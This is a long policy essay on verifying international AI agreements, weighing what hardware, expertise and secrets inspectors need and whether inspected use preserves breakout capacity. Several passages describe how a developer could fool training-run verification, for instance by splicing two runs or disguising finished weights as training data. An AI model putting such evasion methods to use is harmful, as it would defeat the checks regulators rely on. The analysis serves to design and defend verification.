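The presupposition claim is that nobody can inspect AI training without having much of what AI developers have. An inspectorate might have to buy accelerators, for example, as well as outbid AI companies for engineers. The capacity it needs could be the hardware that does the calculations, the expertise to judge them, or access to developers' secrets, such as a model's weights, data and code. A verification method can require a lot of one and almost none of another, so the claim has to be tested method by method.

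A busy cluster looks much the same whatever it is computing, so every method needs another source of evidence. What the inspector must own depends mostly on what interpreting that evidence requires.

### What the six layers demand

Baker and colleagues sort the options into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use devices attached from outside: network taps, which copy data travelling between machines, and analog sensors, which measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. The table shows what an inspector would need for each layer, reconstructed from their descriptions.

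| Layer | Hardware | Expertise | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip features** | Almost none for routine checks | Chip design and hardware security | Few, if tests run inside the chip |
| **Network taps** | Taps, and secured chips for analysis | How training code moves data around a cluster | Samples of traffic, which may contain weights and data |
| **Analog sensors** | Sensors, and probably a trusted cluster | How efficiently a given job can run | The declared weights, data and code |
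| **Whistleblowers** | An office | Enough to follow a technical complaint | The narrow facts that staff may disclose |
| **Interviews** | An office | Enough to notice inconsistent answers | Answers to agreed questions |
| **Intelligence** | Whatever the agencies already have | Espionage and technical analysis | Whatever the agencies can obtain |

In the first layer, the chip would keep a record of its own work. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. An ordinary laptop can check the signature in a fraction of a second, but it is much harder to know that the certificate is true. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips, or the next generation, are secure enough. Replacing four million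 insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors would also need specialists to strip a random sample of chips down layer by layer and compare them with the published design. Those skills belong mostly to chipmakers and security researchers, so the capacity this layer requires is different from the capacity to train AI.

With a network tap, the inspector doesn't have to trust the chip, because an outside device logs a sample of what the machines send one another. The inspector then checks whether the traffic looks consistent with the declared job. The most thorough taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. If the traffic is encrypted, the inspected party also has to share the key.

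Analog sensors are simpler to attach but harder to interpret. The share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work can vary from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, so an inspector can't tell from a power reading how many operations a job performed. The inspector has to estimate how efficiently a competent engineer could have run the declared job and treat any surplus machine time as suspicious. Suppose a company declares a run of 10^26 FLOP that took 29 days on 100,000 accelerators with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each, which implies 40 per cent of peak speed. If the company really achieved 50 per cent, the job took only 23 days, and the machines were free for nearly six more. In that time they could have performed another 2.5 × 10^25 operations, two and a half times the EU's threshold. To rule this out, an inspector would need much the same knowledge of performance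 engineering that frontier companies pay for.

The layers that rely on people need no accelerators. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a large violation would usually have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies send relevant staff on regular visits to an office that the inspector controls, where a whistleblower would not stand out. They say it is unclear how reliable these layers are, since a government could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched team. AI could also reduce the number of witnesses by doing more of the engineering. States with weak intelligence agencies could rely on the United States and China, which would be watching each other anyway.

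### Why some methods need a trusted cluster

A sensor reading is evidence only if the inspector knows what the declared job should have produced. The most direct way to find out is to run part of the job again with the real weights and data. The company won't hand those over, and the inspector can't rely on the company's own machines, which might return whatever answer the company wants.

A trusted cluster is meant to satisfy both sides. The inspector supplies, guards and operates the computers, while the inspected party controls the room around them. The inspected party can block cables and radio signals, watch the screens, and search people for storage devices as they leave. A lot of information goes in, but very little comes out, perhaps only whether each test passed.

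This protects a model's weights better than it protects smaller secrets. A model with one trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If inspectors ran 300 tests per visit and smuggled out one yes-or-no answer from each, they would leave with 300 bits, so they would need about 50 billion visits to copy the whole model. But 300 bits is more than enough to hold the number of weights or a useful training setting. The company might notice the smuggling if it knows what answers to expect.

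Ideally, the trusted cluster would contain the same kind of chips as the cluster under inspection. But an American inspector checking Chinese chips would then be relying on hardware that might contain a hidden function. The inspected company could instead convert its code to run on the inspector's chips, or the inspector could simulate the suspect chip in software. One specialist whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead of simulation at around 10,000 times, which makes it practical only for tiny tests. Baker and colleagues think replicas of individual sections of the inspected cluster could be enough. An inspector may therefore have to own some of a rival's technology, but perhaps only a few racks.

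### Replaying a training run

The main use for a trusted cluster is recomputation, or running part of a declared computation again to see whether it gives the declared result. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a version called proof-of-learning, partly so that developers could prove they had trained a disputed model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to agreements between governments. His system would work in four steps:

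1. Each chip occasionally saves a copy of the portion of the model's weights in its memory. The copy acts as a fingerprint of the training that the chip took part in.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and copies of the whole model at intervals, called checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints. The developer matches each one to a transcript, using short codes that identify a file without revealing its contents.
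4. The two sides securely rerun parts of the transcript and check that the training really leads to the saved weights.

Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, because a random sample is of little use if some chips are missing from the list. Shavit presented this as a design with open problems. He acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features, and that owners might not be able to add them.

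How much hardware the inspector needs depends on how much of the run a cheat has to falsify. Imagine a run of 10^26 FLOP divided into 100,000 equal segments, of which 1 per cent are false. The chance that 300 randomly chosen segments are all genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so replaying 300 segments finds a false one with about 95 per cent probability. That takes 0.3 per cent of the run's compute. The table shows how quickly this share rises when fewer segments are false. The run would occupy 100,000 accelerators for 29 days at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, and the last column gives the number of accelerators an inspector would need to finish in the same time.

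| False segments | Share to replay for 95% assurance | Compute for replay | Inspector's accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 300 |
| 100 | 3% | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 26,000 |
| 1 | 95% | 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 95,000 |

These figures assume that the inspector picks segments at random after the developer hands in the transcript. They also assume that an honest segment always gives the same result when replayed, and that a false one never does. If replay exposed only half of the false segments tested, the inspector in the first row would need about 600 replays.

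The bottom row is a realistic problem. A cheat could join the beginning of one genuine training run to the end of another and present them as a single run. Every segment would replay correctly except the one at the join, and 300 random replays would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. Baker and colleagues note that running tests that need little compute on every segment works better here. For example, the weights normally change by small amounts, so a sudden jump between two checkpoints would look suspicious. If such tests are reliable, the inspector can stay near the top of the table.

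Storage is another cost, though the developer pays it. Restarting training from a checkpoint requires the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights. For a trillion-weight model, a checkpoint could take up about 12 terabytes, so 100,000 checkpoints would fill 1.2 million terabytes. At an assumed $15 a terabyte, the disks would cost $18 million, compared with about $140 million to rent the accelerators for the run at $2 an hour. With a tenth as many checkpoints, the disks would cost a tenth as much, but each segment would be ten times longer, and replaying 300 of them would take 3 per cent of the run's compute.

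Training runs also aren't exactly reproducible by default. Computers round off numbers as they calculate, and different chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Over many steps, the results of two honest runs diverge. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh got around this by recording rounding decisions, so that different types of GPU could reproduce each other's training exactly. They demonstrated this on small models, the largest a version of GPT-2 with just over 100 million weights. An inspector could also tolerate small differences, and Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which the variation between honest runs was much smaller than the signs of cheating.

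A cheat might instead write training code that copies finished weights out of a file disguised as data. The replay would match perfectly even though no training had happened. Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed several defences in 2023, such as making the developer start from verifiably random weights and use the data in a random order. They also tested whether each checkpoint had memorised the data it was most recently trained on, as a genuine one should. But a random order isn't possible when a model generates its own data during training, as happens in much of the reinforcement learning that developers now rely on. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated that data, which is more work and less certain.

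Prototype builders have mostly started with inference, where they can replay a reply by running the finished model again on the same input. Some expect to rely on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss recomputation, cryptographic proofs, sensors and other ways to produce evidence without full access to a system. No published demonstration has yet replayed a frontier training run while a capable state tried to deceive the inspectors.

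### FlashProve and checking without a cluster

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the inspector's need for a trusted cluster. The inspected party does the calculation and attaches a short mathematical proof that it did so correctly. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the calculation or seeing the secret inputs.

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that does this for inference. The company providing a model publishes a fingerprint of its weights, then sends a reply with a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. The tests used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token (a short piece of text). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that checking a proof for a 1,024-token request took about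 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, and needed no GPU. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

Proving every reply would therefore take an impractical amount of computing power, but a provider could prove a sample. If it proved one reply in 1,000, the extra demand would be about 72 ÷ 1,000, or 7 per cent. A company that used 100,000 accelerators to serve customers would need roughly 7,200 more. This is only a rough guide because the main test compared proving with the work of reading a prompt and produced just one new token per request (Ticong, *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*). Writing a long reply normally takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the percentage could be lower in ordinary use.

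The inspector does very little of the work. For a million replies, it would receive 1,000 proofs, totalling about 19 gigabytes, and could check them on a single processor thread in under six hours. If the provider had secretly used a different model for 1 per cent of the replies, the inspector would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing all the substituted replies. The provider would have to record all its replies before learning which ones the inspector wanted proved; otherwise it could answer only those honestly.

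So proofs turn the presupposition claim around. The inspector needs hardly any hardware, but the party under inspection needs more than it had before.

The prototype isn't ready for this use. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists several limits, including a maximum of 1,024 tokens, far shorter than many real conversations. FlashProve covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and picks its words without randomness, whereas commercial services normally do neither. When the researchers scored 192 replies from a conventional version of the model, none matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. A provider would have to change how it serves customers or accept a check that permits some differences. The time taken to produce a proof might also leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic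 left for later.

Anthropic sees a role for such proofs in international agreements. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes its suggestion that they could help in "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) mentions checks on whether a company keeps its commitments about computing capacity. FlashProve could support a rule that companies may offer only approved models. It can't show how much compute was used to train a model, or what the provider's other machines were doing. To show by proofs alone that a cluster ran only inference, the operator would have to account for nearly all of the cluster's work. At 72 times the normal compute, the cluster would then spend less than 2 per cent of its time serving users.

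### Proofs of training are further behind

In 2023 Shavit dismissed cryptographic proofs for large training runs as too inefficient. Published systems have since improved, but mostly for inference or small adjustments to finished models. They also usually prove a calculation done in whole numbers instead of the arithmetic that GPUs perform. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, which does prove training. It took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. A frontier model may have 100,000 times as many weights and train for hundreds of thousands of steps.

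Even if proving training took only 72 times as much compute as the training itself, which is FlashProve's overhead for inference, proving a 29-day run would keep the same accelerators busy for nearly six more years. Proving a random 0.3 per cent of the run's segments would be more plausible, and would take about 22 per cent of the run's compute. Replaying the same segments in a trusted cluster would take 0.3 per cent. Researchers who want proofs for frontier training aim for an overhead of a few per cent, because they doubt that companies would accept much more.

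They could still succeed. According to Anthropic, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second, which is more than 5,000 times faster, although the hardware may not have been identical. A similar improvement for training would remove most of the inspector's need for accelerators. For now, an agreement limiting training would have to rely on replay or on the less precise layers.

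### Judging whether a model is dangerous

Better proofs would not remove the need for expertise. Once engineers have built a reliable replay system, using it to confirm that a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP could be fairly routine. But an agreement might instead prohibit models that can help someone make a biological weapon. Inspectors would then need to test what the model can do, and a poor test could make a dangerous model look harmless. They would need biologists and people who know how to get the best performance out of the model. If the developer's staff are much better at that than the inspectors, the inspectors will underestimate the model.

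Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, separates two verification tasks. Developers examine systems they control to check that they built them correctly, while outside verifiers have to rely on signals from another party. The outside task has all the technical difficulty of the internal one, plus the problem of trust. On this account, an inspector of dangerous capabilities needs to understand how to test a model at least as well as the developer does, even if it never trains one.

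Inspectors could do some of this work without being given the weights. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The tests used hardware designed to hide Anthropic's model from the institute and the institute's questions from Anthropic. This reduces the inspector's access to secrets, but writing good questions still takes just as much skill.

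Baker and colleagues also consider AI auditors, software agents that would examine a company's code and data inside a secure cluster. An agent's memory, unlike a human's, can be wiped before any information leaves the cluster. To use such agents, the inspector would need a capable AI model of its own, which is probably the most literal form of the presupposition claim. It would also have to keep other parties from stealing that model. If it rented a model from a leading developer, that developer would supply the auditor of its competitors and perhaps of itself. An open model might avoid this conflict of interest, but it might be less capable than the models under inspection.

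Human inspectors are also hard to recruit because AI companies pay more than inspectorates do, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues found. Hiring 100 senior engineers at $500,000 each, the bottom of the industry range, would cost $50 million a year, more than half of the OPCW's annual budget of around €80 million. This hiring cost is still much less than the cost of the training run in the example above, so the obstacle is the pay scale of international organisations more than the total sum.

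Pay may matter less than the comparison suggests, because some specialists accept less money for public work. The UK AI Security Institute has hired researchers from leading AI companies, although its highest advertised salaries have been about £145,000. But a national institute can offer long careers and interesting research, while an international inspector might spend much of the year travelling between data centres.

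Few people work on AI verification. nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop on checking compliance with AI treaties, said to be the first of its kind, attended by only about 40 people. More money can't immediately create experienced inspectors in a field this small. But many of the relevant skills already exist in computer security, where Baker and colleagues expect to find the most useful recruits.

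To keep those recruits up to date, inspectors might have to train experimental models themselves, which would require a research cluster as well as a trusted one. Nobody has shown how large the research cluster would have to be. University researchers learn a lot about large models by experimenting on much smaller ones, but some abilities and problems have appeared only at large scale.

### Inspecting warheads without owning any

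Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it from seeking help to make them. In 2007, Norway began working with the United Kingdom and VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, on how a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead. But a detector good enough to identify a warhead could also reveal how to build one.

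Their answer was an information barrier. A radiation detector and its electronics sit inside a closed box and measure gamma rays from the object, which reveal the type of plutonium inside. The box compares the measurement with an agreed standard and shows only a green or a red light. The host has to be sure nothing else leaks out, and the inspector has to be sure the host hasn't rigged the light to turn green every time. The two countries therefore developed the device together and kept it simple enough for experts from both sides to understand. With several identical boxes, inspectors can choose some at random to take apart and use another for the measurement. Baker and colleagues want similar treatment for network taps and sensors.

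Britain and Norway swapped roles in a 2009 exercise in Norway, with Norwegians playing a nuclear-armed state and British participants playing the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The inspectors used seals, tags and cameras to follow the object through dismantlement, because a green light is worthless if someone switches the container afterwards. The countries held another exercise in Britain in 2010 on how much access a weapons site could safely allow.

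In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method even closer to a zero-knowledge proof. The host secretly loads a set of neutron detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. When inspectors expose the detectors to neutrons that have passed through a genuine warhead, the image and its negative cancel, leaving a blank picture. A fake leaves a visible pattern. The inspectors choose which detectors go with which warhead, so the host can't prepare a special set for a fake. A later team showed that the approach works with arrangements of metal cubes.

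These projects are good evidence that an inspector doesn't need to own the prohibited object, or even see it clearly, but weaker evidence that an inspector doesn't need expertise. Britain had designed warheads and could help decide what the box should measure, whereas a group of countries with no such experience would have had to take more on trust. When the IAEA investigated Iraq's weapons designs in the 1990s, it borrowed specialists from nuclear-armed states. Britain and Norway are also allies, so their exercises couldn't test how well the boxes would work between governments that expected each other to cheat.

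An information barrier also needs a simple question. The type of plutonium in a container is a physical fact with an agreed measure, and the same is more or less true of the number of operations in a training run. There is no comparable measurement of whether a model is dangerous. An AI inspector could put a green light on the outside of a trusted cluster, but people with frontier expertise would still have to decide what should turn it on.

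One current proposal is for Australia to supply AI verification, which would put it in a position somewhat like Norway's. Australia has no leading AI developer, so companies would have less reason to fear that it wanted their secrets for a national competitor. It also has technical experience in arms control, since it hosts about twenty of the monitoring sites and laboratories that the nuclear test ban treaty provides for. It could easily afford a few hundred accelerators. But Australia is a close ally of the United States, and China might assume that anything Australian inspectors learned would reach Washington. China could ask for inspectors from several countries, or accept Australian equipment without Australian staff. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

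Middle powers would also have trouble gaining the necessary experience, because most frontier models come from the United States and China. Australia would probably have to recruit from the companies it inspected or send its own people to work there for a time. Either arrangement could produce capable inspectors, but they would be inspecting former employers who knew them well.

### How strong the presupposition claim is

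The strong version of the presupposition claim, that only a rival to the inspected laboratories can inspect them, is mostly wrong about hardware. Witnesses and intelligence agencies can supply evidence without accelerators, and replay might need only 300 accelerators to check a run on 100,000. In a full year, those 300 could perform about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold. The strong version becomes right if inspectors must find ten false segments in 100,000 and have no test that needs less compute than replay. They would then need 26,000 accelerators, enough to train three models a year the size of the one they were checking.

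The gap between those two inspectors could shrink as algorithms improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that compute requirements halve every eight months. At that rate, in three years the 300 accelerators could train in a year a model that would take about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP today. An inspector couldn't easily exploit this, because the inspected party would control what leaves a trusted cluster. A government that ran both the inspectorate and the building would be less constrained.

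Replay requires the inspector's machines to hold real weights and data, but the inspector's staff don't have to see them. If proofs of training became practical, the machines wouldn't need to hold them either. A trusted cluster that served several companies would need strong security, because it would contain each company's most valuable files, and a single theft could spread more capability than most of the violations inspectors were looking for.

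The claim is strongest for expertise, particularly when the rules concern what a model can do. An inspectorate enforcing such rules would need people who understand frontier models, and perhaps a research cluster to keep their skills current. Neither the staff nor the cluster has to match a leading company's, but if the cluster grew large enough to train dangerous models, someone outside the inspectorate would have to check what it was training.

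## Whether permitted and inspected use preserves the capacity

An inspectorate that owns 300 accelerators adds almost nothing to the world's stock. The inspected clusters matter far more, because an agreement that checks how they run usually lets them keep running. The preservation argument, reconstructed here, has four steps:

1. Checking what a cluster does makes sense only if its owner may use it.
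2. Permitted use earns money, which pays for chips, data centres and engineers.
3. The chips that remain shorten breakout time.
4. The agreement therefore leaves more dangerous capacity than its alternative would.

Supporters of verification have raised some of these steps as objections and tried to answer them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) ask whether their plan takes too much risk by letting chips exist. They answer that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would probably be enough.

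### Whether checking use means allowing it

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in declared facilities, where owners could keep running existing models under supervision. Scher and colleagues write that "monitoring is what permits the continued safe use of AI chips."

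However, a shutdown would also need inspectors. Under the same draft, owners must switch off any hardware whose use inspectors can't verify, and broken or surplus chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. So verification doesn't always require chips to be in use, although checking workloads does.

In his LessWrong survey, David claims that verification tools would let data centres resume work after a pause. This claim is based on the rule about switching chips off. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that security features in chips that could resist a capable state would take two to five years. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking them. If a pause began before the tools were ready, some data centres might stay switched off until they were.

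This supports the preservation argument only if governments would otherwise have kept the data centres off for a long time. Few governments would leave such expensive equipment unused indefinitely, but a frightening enough accident could lead more of them to do so.

Some proposals avoid the dark period. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) recommends "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would read internal messages, code and records of computer use, and could question staff. The article argues that this needs no new technology and would reveal few secrets that spies couldn't already steal. If so, data centres could run throughout a slowdown. But Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that governments would find such broad access hard to accept, and one that already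 suspects espionage may not want to make spying easier.

### Whether permitted use pays for more capacity

AI chips typically last only a few years, so a stock shrinks if nobody replaces them. Permitted use therefore matters mostly because it keeps chip factories in business. Suppose a country has a million accelerators of evenly spread ages, and each lasts five years. If production stops, 400,000 remain after three years. If owners may replace old chips, the country still has a million, along with the factories and the people who run them.

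The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let AI chip production continue under monitoring. Its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could limit annual output to the replacement of ageing chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". The treaty would also restrict research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, so the industry would survive without advancing much.

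An agreement could also spread chips to new owners. The draft denies AI chips to countries outside the treaty but presumes approval for sales between members, which Scher and colleagues describe as an incentive to join. This resembles the nuclear bargain, in which countries gained access to technology by accepting inspection. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw, so sales of chip-making equipment would need the Council's consent.

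The main objection is that customers pay for AI whether or not inspectors are present. To help preserve the capacity, verification would have to attract more customers or reassure more investors, and the limits that come with it would probably do the opposite. Developers buy many accelerators to train new models, and investors are paying partly for models that don't exist yet. A company that could only run its current models would still have revenue, but much less reason to build another large training cluster.

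Investment could hold up better if companies expected the limits to end soon. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that developers confident that a fixed-term agreement would lapse could use the remaining time to prepare for faster development. A company might sign power contracts, put up buildings and order chips for the month after expiry. Finke recommends a fixed period followed by conditions that a new organisation would set, which would make the restart date harder to predict. But the incentive to prepare comes from the expiry date, so a fixed-term ban without workload inspection would also create it.

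### How the stock and the inspectors divide the time

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats breakout time as an open issue for monitoring compute. For a training run, the calculation is simple:

breakout time = preparation time + (FLOP required ÷ FLOP per second available)

At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, 100,000 accelerators complete 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, and 5,000 take about 579 days. Inspectors don't change either figure. They affect how much of the time is left when other governments find out:

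time to respond = breakout time − time to detect

The table compares two speeds of detection. The last row assumes that the party has taken its data centre apart but kept the chips, and needs four months to rebuild it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far has taken roughly that long, according to Epoch AI figures that Finke cites.

| What remains | Breakout time | Left if detected after 7 days | Left if detected after 60 days |
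|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 accelerators, running | 29 days | 22 days | None |
| 20,000 accelerators, running | 145 days | 138 days | 85 days |
| 5,000 accelerators, running | 579 days | 572 days | 519 days |
| 100,000 accelerators, in storage | 149 days | 142 days | 89 days |

For the largest running cluster, quick detection gives three weeks' warning and slow detection gives none, while for the smallest the speed of detection hardly matters. This supports the preservation argument's claim that the retained stock sets the breakout time. It also means that a government that keeps a large stock has to rely much more on its inspectors. Storing the chips does about as much good as removing four-fifths of them, provided that inspectors would notice someone rebuilding the data centre.

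These times could be shorter. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 sustains about two and a half times the speed used here, which would cut 29 days to 12. They also set the prohibited level much lower than 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, before most inspectors could get to the site. A run of that size would be far below today's frontier and probably not dangerous in itself, so what matters is how quickly inspectors could stop a run once it had passed the limit.

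In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart warn that small sites could also combine, with several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carrying out one large run together. Twenty such groups would have 100,000 chips and, if communication caused no delay, could finish in 29 days a run that would take one group 579 days. An agreement that retains many medium-sized data centres therefore has to provide for inspecting them as well.

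Other measures lengthen breakout time without removing chips. One is to allow only slow links between small groups of chips, and Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128. If a party needed two months to rewire 100,000 accelerators, its breakout time would rise from 29 days to about 90, and inspectors would have a chance to see the rewiring.

Governments could also make the retained chips easy to disable. Scher and colleagues want to concentrate chips in declared facilities partly so that other countries could find and stop them if necessary, and they list remote switches as a possible control. A similar idea appears in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence by ten years. According to Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which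 data centres are built or placed so that others can disable them if the deal collapses. The stock would stay large, but a party that broke the agreement couldn't count on keeping its chips. A government that feared a surprise attack might object to this arrangement.

Removing the chips altogether would delay superintelligence the longest. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments also dismantled the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They don't think the extra time is clearly worth losing all the useful work that chips can do. Their estimate also assumes algorithms don't improve. If a dangerous model came to need only a few hundred chips, the loss of the large factories would matter much less.

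### When the stock grows during a pause

Developers can keep buying chips while training is paused. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower who both stop improving their AI while their computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, because it learns most of what it knows from the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes.

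If the follower waits a year before cheating, it has four times as much compute and can catch up in 8.61 months. After two years it needs only 5.74 months. The gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed, but the leader now has less than half as long to respond as it would have had at the start.

More monitoring can compensate for a while. In Gan's model a cheat is deterred if

m ≥ ξ ÷ w

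where m is the expected number of times per month that monitoring would reveal the cheating, w is the number of months available for a response, and ξ measures the temptation to cheat. With ξ at 0.383, m must be at least 0.032 at the start of the pause and 0.067 after two years. But monitoring costs money, and in Gan's example neither country would pay for more than 0.056. The agreement therefore stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, it couldn't begin.

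Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it may sound. At the minimum level of monitoring, a cheat who starts on the first day has a 68 per cent chance of not being detected in time. The threat works because the cheat has a lot to lose. Reducing the chance of escaping detection to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which is over three times as much as the countries would pay for.

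Gan presents the inputs, including how much each country values survival and control, as illustrations. The model also treats a temporary lead in capability as decisive. In the main example, if the leader did nothing until the pause ended after 36 months, the cheating follower would overtake the frozen frontier, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first. These are reasons not to treat the dates as forecasts. In real agreements, as in the model, a growing stock makes the same inspection less effective each year.

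Gan's model is the best support for the preservation argument in the recent literature, although it counts against growth in compute more than against inspection. In the model, a limit on chips would stop the response time from shrinking, because nothing else that affects catch-up changes while both countries comply. The problem is more serious for long pauses. Gan describes the plan in *AI 2040* as including a pause from 2035 to 2040. Over those five years, the stock of compute would grow 32-fold if it doubled every year and about a thousandfold if it doubled every six months, though the faster rate is hard to believe in a period without new frontier models.

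### Four designs and what each leaves standing

Negotiators could respond by limiting the hardware, limiting what owners do with it, or settling for information about both.

The most drastic design is to *shut down or destroy large clusters*. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for governments to shut down all large GPU clusters. The treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI have since drafted is more permissive. Even a complete shutdown would leave trained engineers, published algorithms and models that people have already downloaded.

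Governments could instead cap the stock of chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), also from MIRI, describes a moratorium on making new AI chips. Only a few dozen advanced factories would have to stop, and rival governments could check this through satellite images and electricity use, without examining anyone's workloads. Existing clusters could keep running until they wore out. Barnett and colleagues think this might delay dangerous AI by decades, but only if governments acted soon enough. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers a related limit on the size, number or location of data centres.

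Most recent proposals *let clusters run but limit their uses*. The treaty by Scher and colleagues does this, as does whole-lab inspection. The "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing resources. Its name suggests a pause, so much of the hardware would presumably survive.

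The least demanding design requires only declaration and warning, without removing any chips. Daley proposes an international version, in which the United States and China would each declare their large training runs to a joint body. Fist and colleagues describe an American example, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

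| Design | Supporters | What stays | What holds back a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shut down or destroy clusters** | Yudkowsky | Skills, algorithms, existing models and small sets of chips | The time needed to rebuild |
| **Cap the stock** | Barnett and colleagues, as one option | Existing clusters, until the chips wear out | A stock that stops growing or shrinks |
| **Limit uses** | Scher and colleagues, AI Frontiers | Clusters, chip factories and most staff | Quick detection and the ability to switch chips off |
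| **Declare and warn** | Daley | Everything, including future growth | Only the reaction of other governments |

The preservation argument applies most clearly to limits on use, because only they combine intrusive checks on workloads with a large permitted industry. Declaration and warning preserve more capacity, but they require so little of the industry that it would be odd to credit them with its survival. A production moratorium preserves less over time and needs less inspection. Someone worried about preservation can therefore support verification without accepting running clusters.

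Scher and colleagues combine limits on use with an optional cap on production, which would stop breakout time from shrinking while people kept using today's models.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI research, meaning research done increasingly by AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification would let the US and China slow this research without having to trust each other.

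Pacing would probably preserve more hardware than a halt. Fist and colleagues propose thresholds for when automated research becomes too risky. Past a threshold, governments would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI faster. Chips that had been training the next model might instead run existing models for hospitals or test safety measures. AI Frontiers similarly expects developers to spend large amounts of compute on making models harder to misuse.

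Some supporters of verification also want the industry to expand. The full report from the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends both preparing verification measures with China and having Congress ensure that companies can build data centres in America. A critic could reasonably call this combination inspected growth. But the report separately justifies building data centres as a way to keep America ahead in AI, so its support for construction doesn't appear to depend on inspection.

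If a government later decided that pacing wasn't enough, it would have to halt a larger industry than existed when pacing began. Chips redirected to safety work would also be easy to switch back, since a cluster that ran safety tests in the morning could begin ordinary training in the afternoon. Pacing therefore needs inspectors who can tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and they won't always be able to. Training a model to resist manipulation, for example, may also make it generally more capable.

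### Whether managed limits make the capacity respectable

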